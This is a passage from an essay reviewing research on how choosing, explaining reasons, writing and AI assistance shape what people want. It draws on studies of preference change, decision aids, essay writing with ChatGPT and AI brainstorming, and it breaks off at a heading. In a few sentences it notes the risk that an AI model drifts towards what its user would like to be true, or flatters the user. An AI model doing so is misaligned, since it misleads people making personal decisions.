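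Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, object that the procedure would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's liking for apples is 8 out of 10 and her liking for bananas is 6, and neither ever changes. Ratings are imprecise, and at first she gives both fruits a 7. The researcher sees a tie and offers her a choice, and she takes the apple. When she rates them again, the most likely ratings are 8 and 6. The apple has gained a point and the banana has lost one, so the researcher records a spread of 2. A man with the opposite tastes would take the banana and also produce a spread of 2. If the researcher had ignored their choices and compared apples with bananas, their rating changes would have cancelled out.

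The same reasoning undermines an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally. When they were then offered the rejected sticker and the third one, they took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The experimenters had expected 50% if choosing had no effect. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and B is above C in only one of those three orders. Children with perfectly stable tastes should therefore choose B over C about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

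Chen and Risen then measured the artefact directly. One group ranked fifteen art prints, chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth, and ranked them all again. A second group chose only after both rankings, so the choice could not have caused any change between them. In the first experiment, with 80 people, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places when the choice came between the rankings and by 1.75 places when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came between the rankings and by 0.94 when it came last, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

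In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated. The error matters less than it might seem, because participants' rankings of the prints did move apart before anyone had chosen between them.

Studies that avoid the artefact still find an effect, though a smaller one. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) combined the four studies they considered sound and got an effect size (d) of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants and got 0.40. They found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the figure.

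### When a computer chooses

*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) is the most relevant of these studies for someone deciding how much to leave to an assistant. Its 21 participants rated how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday at each of 80 destinations. The researchers then told them that two destination names would flash on the screen, too briefly to read, and that they should choose one. Only nonsense strings appeared. Each participant pressed the left or right button and only then saw two real destinations, with a star above the one they had supposedly picked. The choice could not have reflected their tastes, so Chen and Risen's objection does not apply.

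The participants nevertheless rated the starred destinations higher than before, though only by about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Ratings of the rejected destinations did not change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice and the participant pressed a button to show which destination it had picked. Ratings in these experiments did not change.

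This evidence is weak on its own because the groups were small, the holidays were imaginary, and, as Izuma and Murayama point out, the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. However, other studies have found similar effects. In *A common mechanism underlying choices influence on preference and memory* (2020), people who chose freely came to like frequently selected cues more, while people whose selections were fixed for them came to like such cues less. The preregistered study *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age* found that blind choices created preferences in toddlers but not in infants.

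The best evidence against the idea that choosing itself changes preferences comes from *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), which reports a large preregistered experiment with real money. Participants first saw eight lotteries, each paired with an alternative that was plainly worse or plainly better. Chance determined whether the alternatives were worse or better, and therefore whether a sensible participant would choose or reject the original lotteries. Participants then chose between each original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. If choosing something makes people like it more, they should have picked the original lotteries more often when they had chosen them earlier. They picked previously chosen lotteries 6.05 times out of 8 and previously rejected ones 6.02 times. The analysis included 586 people, enough to have a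 good chance of detecting even a small effect.

Both results may be right. Lotteries state their prizes and odds exactly, so a person has little need to look to her past choices to learn what she thinks of them, whereas a name like "Greece" leaves her much to imagine. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also say they did not test choices that involve a trade-off. Dana's decision involves a large trade-off, and she has only a vague idea of what either life would be like.

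How long the effect lasts is less certain. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a follow-up in which people still rated their chosen holiday destinations higher three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result because participants in the comparison condition made their choices three years after the others, and the amount of random variation in their answers may have been different by then.

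Even if the effect is real and lasting, it supports the clarifying hypothesis less than it seems to. People in Sharot and colleagues' experiment became fonder of places they had picked without seeing them, although they had learned nothing about the places or themselves. So if Dana feels surer of a decision after making it, that is poor evidence that the decision suits her. Feeling surer may still be useful, because she is more likely to persevere with a move she has grown to like.

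### Changes of mind before the choice

Part of making a decision looks more like finding something out. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people rate 100 snacks, choose one from each of 50 pairs, and then rate them all again. Just before confirming each choice, two of the three groups also used a slider under each snack to show how much they liked it at that moment.

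By then the snacks' ratings had already moved apart, by an average of 4.0 points out of 100 in one group and 6.5 in the other. Only about 2 points of this change remained at the final rating. People whose ratings had moved further apart chose faster and more confidently. The experiment gave people no new information, so the changes in their ratings came from their own thinking.

The changes sometimes reversed people's initial preference. When the first ratings were within 10 points of each other, people chose the snack they had first rated lower, and rated it above the other at the end, in about a fifth of cases. Simple inconsistencies, such as choosing a snack that they rated lower both before and after, were roughly half as common. Lee and Holyoak suggest that the main point of deliberating may be to let people change their minds after careful thought. They also think people may exaggerate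 the difference between two options to reach a choice, which would explain why much of the gap closed afterwards.

If comparing options helps people find out what they want, Dana will lose some of that help when the assistant does the comparing. But judging a snack takes seconds, and nobody has shown that a career decision works the same way.

### Giving reasons

To help Dana, an assistant might well ask her to explain why she likes the idea of teaching. A group of experiments suggests that giving such explanations can lead people to make worse choices.

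In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the comparison group's.

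A student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily wrong. Timothy Wilson accepted this objection and ran another study that let people judge for themselves. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 women five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, two of cats. Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

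Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the researchers telephoned to ask each woman whether she still had her poster, had it on her wall and would keep it over the summer, how much she liked it, and what she would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied. The difference converts to an effect size of about d = 0.7, but it could easily be much smaller because only 40 women answered.

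Wilson and colleagues argue that people often don't know why they like something, so when asked why, they mention whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say that a cat is funny than what is good about a Monet. People then adopt the preference that their stated reasons imply, choose on that basis, and return to their old taste once the reasons fade. Consistent with this, the women who gave reasons liked their posters as much as the others did on the day they chose them. In an earlier study of political attitudes, analysing reasons changed the minds of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot.

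Wilson's finding does not show that people should go with their gut, though it is sometimes taken that way. The comparison groups were free to think about the jams and posters as they normally would; they just did not have to give reasons. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the jam experiment as a famous example in the argument for trusting gut feelings. A stronger claim, that people make better complex decisions while something else occupies their attention, has done badly in replications.

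### Defending a choice one never made

The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people to explain choices they had not made. A participant looks at photographs of two faces and points to the one she finds more attractive. The experimenter hands her the photograph and asks why she chose it. In some rounds, he uses a card trick to give her the photograph she rejected.

Most people do not notice when the face they chose is swapped for another. In one version of the experiment, participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained their supposed choice without difficulty, and some people in these studies mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Researchers have since found it in choices of jam and tea, and in answers to moral and political questions.

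Their later work also suggests that the mistake can change what people want. When participants chose again from the same pairs, they were more likely to pick the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot explain this, because a person with stable tastes would tend to go back to her original choice. But the experiment does not separate the effect of believing that one chose a face from the effect of inventing reasons for choosing it.

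People care little about which photographed face they choose, but they do notice when a waiter brings them the wrong meal. Dana would certainly notice if the assistant mixed up the two cities. She might not notice if its summary of her reasons for wanting to leave emphasised "more responsibility" more than she had. If she then explained to Luis why responsibility matters to her, she might come to believe that it does.

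Cognitive dissonance theory, which underlies much of this research, has had failures too. In a classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will change their opinion more than those who did not. *When replication fails* (2024) discusses a replication across many laboratories that did not find this difference. So a sense of free choice may matter less than the theory implies, at least when people put an argument into words.

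### Decision aids for patients

The best evidence that structured help can improve a personal decision comes from medicine. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options without recommending one, gives the probabilities of their benefits and harms, and helps the patient consider which of these matter to her. Some include a values-clarification exercise, in which she might rate how much she cares about avoiding an operation compared with being free of pain.

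The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024) combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. In the 21 trials that measured whether people made informed choices that matched their values, with 9,377 participants, those who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so as those who received usual care (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Patients who used an aid also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and about 8 points lower on feeling unclear about their values. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did.

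The result for matching is less clear than it looks, because the measure counts a choice only if it is both informed and consistent with the patient's values. An aid could raise the score just by teaching patients the facts. The values-clarification exercises seem to help a little on their own. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman and colleagues (2021) reviewed trials of such methods and found that they slightly reduced decisional conflict and the number of choices that went against patients' values.

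The evidence on decision aids seems to conflict with Wilson and Schooler's study, in which students chose worse after evaluating every attribute of every course. One likely explanation is that decision aids give patients facts they lacked, while the students who analysed their reasons had to search their own minds. It may also be easier to explain why one wants to avoid an operation than why one likes a Monet. A less reassuring possibility is that trials of decision aids could miss the harm, because they compare a patient's choice with values that she has put into words. If the exercise led her to overrate whatever is easy to say, her choice and her stated values would shift together and still match. Measuring satisfaction weeks later could reveal the problem, as it did with the posters, and the closest outcome in the Cochrane review is regret. Regret did not fall with decision aids, but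 it did not rise either, which suggests that they do not do this kind of harm on a large scale.

### Predictions for the four kinds of help

When an assistant only asks questions, Dana still compares the options and chooses for herself, so she should keep any benefits of doing so. Her choice should depend heavily on how the questions are worded. If the assistant asks what she knows about teachers' hours, or what an ordinary Tuesday would look like, it works somewhat like a decision aid, and her choice should hold up better. If it keeps asking why she wants to teach, she is likely to settle on reasons that are easy to state, such as long holidays, and lean towards whichever option they favour. This shift should be larger for her than for someone who has already worked in a school, and should wear off within weeks.

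Suggestions should help most when they come with facts, since the clearest benefit of decision aids is that patients learn from them. There is little reason to expect Dana to care less about an option because the assistant suggested it. The people in Sharot and colleagues' experiment didn't come up with the holiday destinations either, yet they grew fonder of the ones they believed they had picked. But the better-paid job should look stronger if the list begins with salaries than if it begins with what each week would be like.

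The research supports two opposite predictions about drafting. Choice blindness research suggests that Dana may accept wording that misses what she meant, defend it to other people and gradually come to want what it describes. The computer-choice experiments suggest that she will feel little attachment to a goal she did not choose. The outcome probably depends on whether she feels the goal is her own. She is likely to become attached to a draft, including any errors, if she picks it from several or reads it as a record of what she said. If she simply receives a finished goal, she is likely to care about it less and drop it sooner.

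When the assistant decides, Dana should gain the least attachment to the outcome, and she also misses the chance to compare the two cities herself. The loss of attachment should be small, because studies where people chose for themselves found effects of around 0.3 or 0.4. It could be even smaller if she thinks of following the advice as her own decision. Sharot and colleagues' participants could not think of it that way because the computer gave them no say. Missing the comparison could matter more, particularly if her first inclination was wrong and ten minutes of weighing the two cities would have changed it.

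## The argument that writing is thinking

If Dana decides to become a teacher, she has to explain the decision on the application form, in a message to Luis, and perhaps in a note to herself. An assistant could write all three in a minute. Many writers think she would lose something by letting it, because writing is how they find out what they think. Some say it is also how they find out what they want. *On Being Written* (Dron, 2023) quotes the essayist Joan Didion's explanation that she wrote to discover, among other things, "What I want and what I fear."

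### From a hunch to a sentence

The programmer and investor Paul Graham makes the best-known recent version of the argument in *Writes and Write-Nots* (2024). He predicts that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write, because AI has removed the pressure to learn. He thinks this is worse than the disappearance of blacksmiths, since "there's a kind of thinking that can only be done by writing." He compares the ability to write to physical strength, which most jobs used to build and which people now have only if they choose to exercise.

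"Writing is thinking", a 2025 editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, makes a narrower case. It argues that scientists who write up their own work discover their main message by sorting years of data into a story. It accepts AI help with grammar, literature searches and writer's block, but objects to having a model write the whole article, because readers would then get the model's thoughts instead of the researchers'.

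O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, an essay with the same title, gives the reasoning in most detail. Applied to Dana, it goes like this:

1. Before she writes, Dana has only a hunch that she wants work that helps people. The hunch fits teaching, nursing and running a kinder team at her present firm.
2. Trying to write it down exposes the gaps. "I want to help people" leaves open which people and how. "I have always wanted to teach" turns out, once she sees it on the screen, to be untrue.
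3. To finish the sentence she has to choose between these possibilities, and the choice settles part of what she wants.
4. If the assistant writes the sentence, it picks one of the possibilities for her, and she never faces the others.

O'Sullivan adds that Dana cannot check afterwards whether she would have reached the same sentence as the assistant, because she skipped the process of working it out herself.

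The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is a claim about psychology that needs evidence, since choosing words might only record a decision that Dana had already made. The fourth assumes that nothing else will settle the question. Graham comes close to assuming this when he quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport: "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." Taken literally, this is false, because people also think in pictures and diagrams, and an idea can develop for months before anyone finds words for it. Dana might settle the question on a long walk or in the back row of a classroom. But the displacement hypothesis requires only the weaker claim that writing is one good way of working out what one wants, and that reading somebody else's draft is a poor replacement.

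### How ideas form on the page

Psychologists began to study the process of writing, rather than the finished text, by asking writers to think aloud as they worked. Hayes and Flower (1980), in *Writing as Problem Solving*, concluded from such recordings that writers work towards goals, that planning, wording and reviewing keep interrupting one another, and that writing can change the goals themselves. These were goals for a text, such as convincing a particular reader. The claim that writing also changes people's goals in life goes beyond this finding.

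In 1987, the education researchers Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia drew a distinction that limits the argument, between knowledge telling and knowledge transforming. In knowledge telling, a writer puts down ideas in the order she remembers them. Dana would be doing this if she wrote that her job is dull, her boss is pleasant and the commute is long. In knowledge transforming, the writer reshapes her ideas to suit a purpose, and her understanding changes along with the text. Suppose Dana is trying to persuade Luis that teaching would give them more evenings together. She looks for an example, remembers how much marking teachers take home, and realizes that she has to drop the claim. Bereiter and Scardamalia found that novices mostly tell and experts more often transform. So a good deal of writing involves little thinking, as O'Sullivan concedes about grant applications.

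Both models assume that writers retrieve ideas already stored in memory. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, think that writers often form their ideas as they write. They describe a person's understanding of a topic as a network of connections built up from all her experience. She cannot inspect this network, but she can respond to a topic by writing a sentence that captures part of what she understands. Writing that sentence makes the part she has expressed less active, so her next sentence draws more on the rest. Galbraith has suggested that this is why contradictions tend to emerge late, after the writer has expressed her most central ideas.

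Dana might write: "I want to teach because I like explaining things. But I only like explaining things to people who have asked, and most fourteen-year-olds haven't." If she had given an assistant only the first sentence and asked for a paragraph, she would probably have received a good one about the joy of explaining.

On this model, the network hardly changes during an hour of writing. This fits the clarifying hypothesis, because it means Dana is bringing out something she already half understood. But Galbraith and Baaijen also say that the first response depends heavily on how the writer specifies the topic. Dana could start in different directions depending on whether she headed the page "Why I want to teach" or "What I would miss", much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's two questions led students to rank the same bets differently.

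A finished text can leave out the thinking that produced it. One of Galbraith and Baaijen's students, writing about whether dependence on the internet is a good thing, went back and forth for several paragraphs. Then she remembered a slogan from alcohol advertising and decided that people should enjoy the internet in moderation. She made that phrase her title, deleted the paragraphs that had led her to it, and wrote a short conclusion. An AI assistant could easily have given her the title and the conclusion without her working through the question.

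She took part in an experiment that Baaijen and Galbraith ran at the University of Groningen to test the theory, reported in *Discovery Through Writing* (2018). The final analysis covered 78 students. They listed ideas for ten minutes, then spent five minutes either summing up their opinion in one sentence or making a structured outline. They then had half an hour to write a newspaper article while software logged every keystroke. Before and after writing, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they knew about the topic.

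Ratings rose more among students who reorganised the whole text as they went. They also rose among students who planned only a single sentence and then wrote spontaneously, starting sentences after short pauses and revising them as they typed. Writing spontaneously after making a full outline did not have this benefit. The students who felt they had learned most did not write the best articles. Spontaneous drafting tended to go with lower quality, so how well Dana's goal reads may be a poor measure of her thinking.

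This evidence for step three is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the type of plan, but the students chose how to type, and some may have typed differently because they were already discovering things. The ratings also measured how much the students felt they knew, and nobody tested what they actually knew. Galbraith and Baaijen say it is an open question whether ideas form in the way they describe, since ordinary sentence-by-sentence problem-solving might produce the same pattern.

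### Writing to learn

Schools provide much larger samples. In *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (2020), the education researcher Steve Graham, with Kiuhara and MacKay, combined 56 experiments in which pupils aged roughly 6 to 18 wrote about what they were studying. Writing improved learning with an effect size of 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, a random pupil who wrote would outscore a random pupil who did not about 58% of the time. The benefit was about the same in science, social studies and mathematics.

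If composing sentences helps people make choices, writing should help pupils most when they have to take a position. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a summary of the same analysis for teachers, lists an effect of 0.42 for argumentative texts and 0.34 for informational ones. But only seven experiments used argumentative texts, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. The original analysis found no reliable difference between kinds of writing activity.

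An earlier review, *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (2004), fits the argument less well. It covered 48 school programmes and also found a small benefit on average. The benefit was larger when the task included metacognitive prompts, meaning prompts to reflect on one's own understanding, and smaller when the assignments were longer. If writing itself produced the benefit, longer assignments should have helped more. Perhaps they bored the pupils or took time from other lessons. But part of the benefit may come from having to answer a good question, which an AI assistant can ask.

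Connected sentences seem to matter. Galbraith and Baaijen describe an experiment in which 100 undergraduates studied texts about astronomy. Two days later, those who had written an essay from memory understood the material better than those who had highlighted it or taken notes, provided they were fairly good at building an organised picture of what they read. Another group had written down everything they could recall. They did as well as the essay writers if their recollections read like an essay, but gained nothing if they had made a list. Dana may therefore gain less from typing bullet points for an assistant to turn into prose than from writing the prose herself.

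All of this research concerns subjects with right answers. A pupil who writes about photosynthesis can check the textbook, but Dana has nothing similar to check her wish to teach against. Writing down their reasons led the women in Wilson and colleagues' poster experiment to choose posters they later liked less. People who write about what they want can fix on whatever is easiest to say. The Groningen results suggest that it might help to keep writing past the first easy reason and to be willing to rearrange everything, but nobody has tested this on choices like the posters.

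### Students who wrote about their own goals

A few trials have come closer to Dana's situation by having students write at length about the future they want. In 2010 Dominique Morisano and colleagues recruited 85 struggling students at a Canadian university. Half of them completed an online programme in which they described their ideal future, turned it into specific goals, and wrote about why each goal mattered and how they would reach it. The others did written exercises that did not involve setting goals. Over the next semester, grades rose by about 0.7 of a grade point in the goal-writing group, compared with 0.2 in the other group.

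Michaéla Schippers and colleagues then tried a similar exercise at a Dutch business school, and in 2020 reported on 2,928 first-year students. Students in the two cohorts that wrote about their goals earned more credits than students in two cohorts that did not. It made no difference whether they wrote about academic goals or other parts of their lives. Students who wrote more and made more specific plans did better.

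The largest randomised test found that online goal-setting exercises had no effect on students' grades, credits or chance of returning for a second year. Christopher Dobronyi, Philip Oreopoulos and Uros Petronijevic (2019) assigned about 1,400 first-year students at a large Canadian university to one of two exercises or to a control task, and offered half of the goal-setters reminders by email or text message. The experiment was precise enough to detect an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, far smaller than the one Morisano and colleagues reported.

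Chance probably explains some of the difference. In a trial of 85 people, an effect has to look large to reach statistical significance, so small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The Dutch study was large, but it compared one year's students with another's, and anything else that changed at the school between those years could have raised the results. Conscientious students also write longer answers and pass more exams, which could explain the link between writing more and doing better.

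Another possibility is that goal-writing may help only students who are in difficulty and have volunteered for help, like those Morisano and colleagues studied. The 2019 trial counts somewhat against this, because the subgroups of students it examined showed no benefit either. But a student who completes the exercise as ordinary coursework may be knowledge telling, whatever her grades.

On this evidence, I would not expect a university-wide exercise to raise grades. That is a separate question from whether writing helps people settle what they want, which none of these trials measured directly. If a student wrote for two hours and realized that she should leave economics for nursing, the exercise would have helped her settle what she wanted, but it would also have lowered her group's rate of returning for a second year.

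### When a model writes the text

The study people cite most often for the fourth step is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine, or no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions while wearing an EEG cap, which records electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers estimated that activity in different brain regions was most strongly linked in people who wrote unaided and most weakly linked in those who used ChatGPT.

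After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with two people in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users were also less likely to say that the essay was fully their own.

These results fit step four but provide little evidence of lasting harm. Pasting in a paragraph takes less work than composing one, so brain activity should differ even if the person's ability hasn't changed. The evidence usually cited for a lasting effect comes from a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. Only 18 people came back, nine from each of those groups. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker links than the unaided writers had shown by their third essay. But this was their first unaided essay in the study, so the other group's extra practice alone could explain the gap. In a published comment,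 Miloš Stanković and colleagues also criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and the inconsistent reporting of results.

Graham's comparison with exercise is a prediction about the effects of years of reliance on AI, and four essays are too few to test it. There is also little evidence from working life. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* notes that we have little direct knowledge of what happens to scientists who let AI do their writing.

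The evidence about ownership is better. Fiona Draxler and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, in which participants produced postcards with different amounts of AI help. People generally did not feel that they owned the text the AI had written, yet they tended not to name the AI as an author when they published it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Having the AI imitate a participant's writing style made no difference to this feeling, so it apparently depended on having a part in making the text.

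Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel (2025) varied how much people had to write. Participants either wrote a short story themselves or wrote a prompt of a required length from which an AI produced the story. They felt less ownership of the story when they used AI, but longer prompts reduced this effect. People who had to write more said they thought harder and added details of the plot. The benefit levelled off once the prompt was between three-quarters of the story's length and its full length.

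Joshi and Vogel's result moves the boundary that O'Sullivan draws. If Dana types "write me a goal about becoming a teacher", the assistant makes almost every choice. If she first writes three paragraphs about the colleague she trained, the school she visited and the salary she is afraid of losing, she has settled much of the goal before the assistant starts. But long prompts also take effort, and people may feel they own whatever they have worked on, whether or not the work taught them anything. A short story is also less personal than a goal. Chi and colleagues' trial tests the more personal case, using AI-written goals.

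### Recognising the right sentence

Defenders of writing with AI reply that coming up with phrases is only part of writing. A person writing alone also rejects the phrases that don't say what she means. An assistant can supply phrases, but only the writer can tell whether one of them is right, because only she knows what she is trying to say. On this view, she is still the author when she selects whole sentences rather than individual words.

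Stafiniak (2026) describes the process at its best in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, an essay he wrote with Claude. The model surveys a subject, he senses what is missing and points towards it, and the model tries again. Something similar could happen to Dana. If the assistant writes that she wants to "inspire the next generation", she might wince and realize that she is thinking of an hour with one pupil who is stuck, which she might not have discovered from a blank page.

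This reply is right about the drafts Dana rejects but less convincing about those she accepts. To recognize a sentence as what she meant, she needs something definite to compare it with, and according to step one she has only a hunch, which many different sentences would fit. The choice blindness experiments are another reason for doubt, because people who missed a swapped photograph went on to explain a choice they had not made. When reading, Dana can also easily accept an approximate word that she would have hesitated to write.

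Stafiniak says his finished articles are not a faithful record of his views, because he lets some of the model's arguments and examples stand if they are interesting enough. He also warns that a model can build a coherent picture that drifts towards what its user would like to be true. He accepts that risk because he offers his philosophical articles as conjectures. But Dana is about to resign from her job, and a slightly too hopeful picture of her future could do her a lot of harm. She can make recognition more reliable by asking for drafts that contradict one another, or by first writing two rough sentences of her own to compare them with.

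### A draft or nothing

Stafiniak's main practical argument is that without AI, the text often would not be written at all. He has a full-time job, and without Claude his ideas would have stayed in notebooks. Other people face higher barriers, such as dyslexia or having to write in a second language. Graham agrees that writing is hard for most people, so many of them will not follow his advice to do it anyway.

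This argument is a strong defence of publishing, but it applies less well to personal goals, because nobody else has to read them. Arango, who has written a book about note-taking, distinguishes writing to perform, which aims to inform or persuade others, from writing to think, where the text is only a record that thinking took place. An assistant can improve Dana's letter of application without displacing her thinking, provided she already knows why she is applying. Her private note can be ungrammatical and four lines long and still help her think.

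For people who would otherwise not reflect at all, a goal drafted by an AI may well be better than none. But an assistant can also help them start by asking one question at a time and leaving them to write the sentences themselves. Arango similarly suggests asking an AI what one's notes have missed while telling it not to rewrite them.

### Talking it through

People made up their minds in conversation long before most of them could write. Milton dictated *Paradise Lost*, and Henry James his late novels. If speech clarifies thought as well as writing does, it may seem that nothing special is lost when an assistant takes over the writing.

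O'Sullivan answers that an author who dictates still produces the language himself. James had to form each sentence, hear it and revise it aloud, and O'Sullivan thinks the long, qualified sentences of James's late style show that the change of method changed his thought. This answer seems correct, and it makes the original claim narrower and more plausible. The claim is now that Dana needs to form connected sentences of her own, by whatever means.

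Talking to an assistant therefore need not displace her thinking. If she speaks for ten minutes about what an ordinary Tuesday would be like and the assistant only asks what happens next, she has produced more sentences than most people write in a diary. But speech disappears, which makes it hard to rearrange, and the Groningen students who felt they had learned most included those who went back and rearranged what they had written. A transcript of her own words would solve that problem, but with a summary in the assistant's words, the assistant would have done the rearranging for her.

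### Otto's notebook

The most philosophical reply is that there is no clear line between Dana's thinking and the tools she thinks with. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that parts of a person's mind can lie outside her head. They imagine two people who want to visit a museum. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook where he writes everything he needs to remember. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for her. Dron similarly calls writing an extension of his mind rather than an expression of what it already contains. If a notebook can be part of a mind, perhaps an assistant can be too, in which case Dana's draft did come from her own thinking.

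Clark and Chalmers mention four features of Otto's case. The notebook is always with him, he can find things in it easily, he trusts it automatically, and each entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some point. They are unsure whether the fourth is strictly necessary. An assistant on Dana's phone could have the first three. A goal that it drafted a minute ago and she has barely read lacks the fourth, and automatic trust without earlier acceptance is the risk under the displacement hypothesis. Notes she dictated last month for the assistant to store would have all four.

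O'Sullivan makes the related point that Otto's notebook holds what Otto has already worked through, whereas a language model does that work itself. This is not enough to refute Clark and Chalmers' whole theory, because they also discuss tools that take over part of a process. Someone who multiplies large numbers on paper, for example, relies on the page for part of the calculation, but the answer is still hers.

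Multiplication, however, has the same answer whoever does it, while what Dana wants depends on Dana. The assistant has only what she has told it about that, so the more of the process it takes over, the less information about her it has to work from. Counting the assistant as part of her mind would not make its drafts more accurate. If it tends to flatter her, that would just count as flattering herself.

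## Experiments on brainstorming and reasoning with AI

Before Dana can choose what to do, she needs options and has to put effort into judging them. An assistant can affect both. Researchers have run many experiments on each, mostly with product ideas, short stories, puzzles and trivia rather than personal decisions.

### Better ideas, more alike

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some people wrote short stories with AI assistance. Raters found these stories more creative than those written without it, but the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) lists later studies that found the same convergence in essays and brainstorming.

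In a 2025 paper, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed earlier experiments in which, Penn Today reports, ChatGPT users had produced more original and useful ideas than other participants. Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, described in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Overall, 94% of the ChatGPT ideas shared overlapping concepts, while every idea from people working without it was unique.

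Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured both the appeal and variety of ideas on the same task. They took 200 ideas for student products under $50 that a university class had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-4 write 200 more. College-age raters then estimated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% or 49% for GPT-4's, depending on the prompt, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas came from GPT-4. To compare the ideas' meanings, the researchers converted each idea into a long list of numbers and calculated how similar each pair of lists was, with 1 as the maximum. GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 or 0.43, against 0.22 for the students' ideas.

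How far ideas converge also depends on what the assistant does. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 486 people to different kinds of help with finding new uses for car parts, such as cameras and speakers. One version of the assistant drafted by rewriting the participant's rough idea. Another made suggestions. A third combined suggesting with questioning by offering three ideas inspired by other fields and then asking questions about the one the participant picked. The table gives the averages. Industry experts rated quality, and a higher diversity score means the group's ideas were less alike.

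| Help | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Ideas, then questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas but also the most similar ones. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of people simply accepted the rewritten version. The questions led people to do more themselves. One participant started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls, learned from the assistant that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, and then developed a personal security system.

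In a second experiment, 640 people invented student products. Rewriting in one step again improved quality but left ideas more alike than questioning did. This time, suggestions kept ideas at least as varied as questions did. The ordinary chatbot did not make ideas more alike in the first experiment either, which conflicts with Meincke's results. Maier and colleagues think this is partly because some participants ignored the limits of the task.

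Convergence is common but not inevitable. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared stories developed over many rounds by networks of people, of AI models and of both. The mixed networks ended with the most varied stories. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier research for testing only a few fixed combinations of tasks, models and users.

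In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote stories under different divisions of labour with an AI. When the AI did more of the creative work, the stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres.

### How the list of options changes the choice

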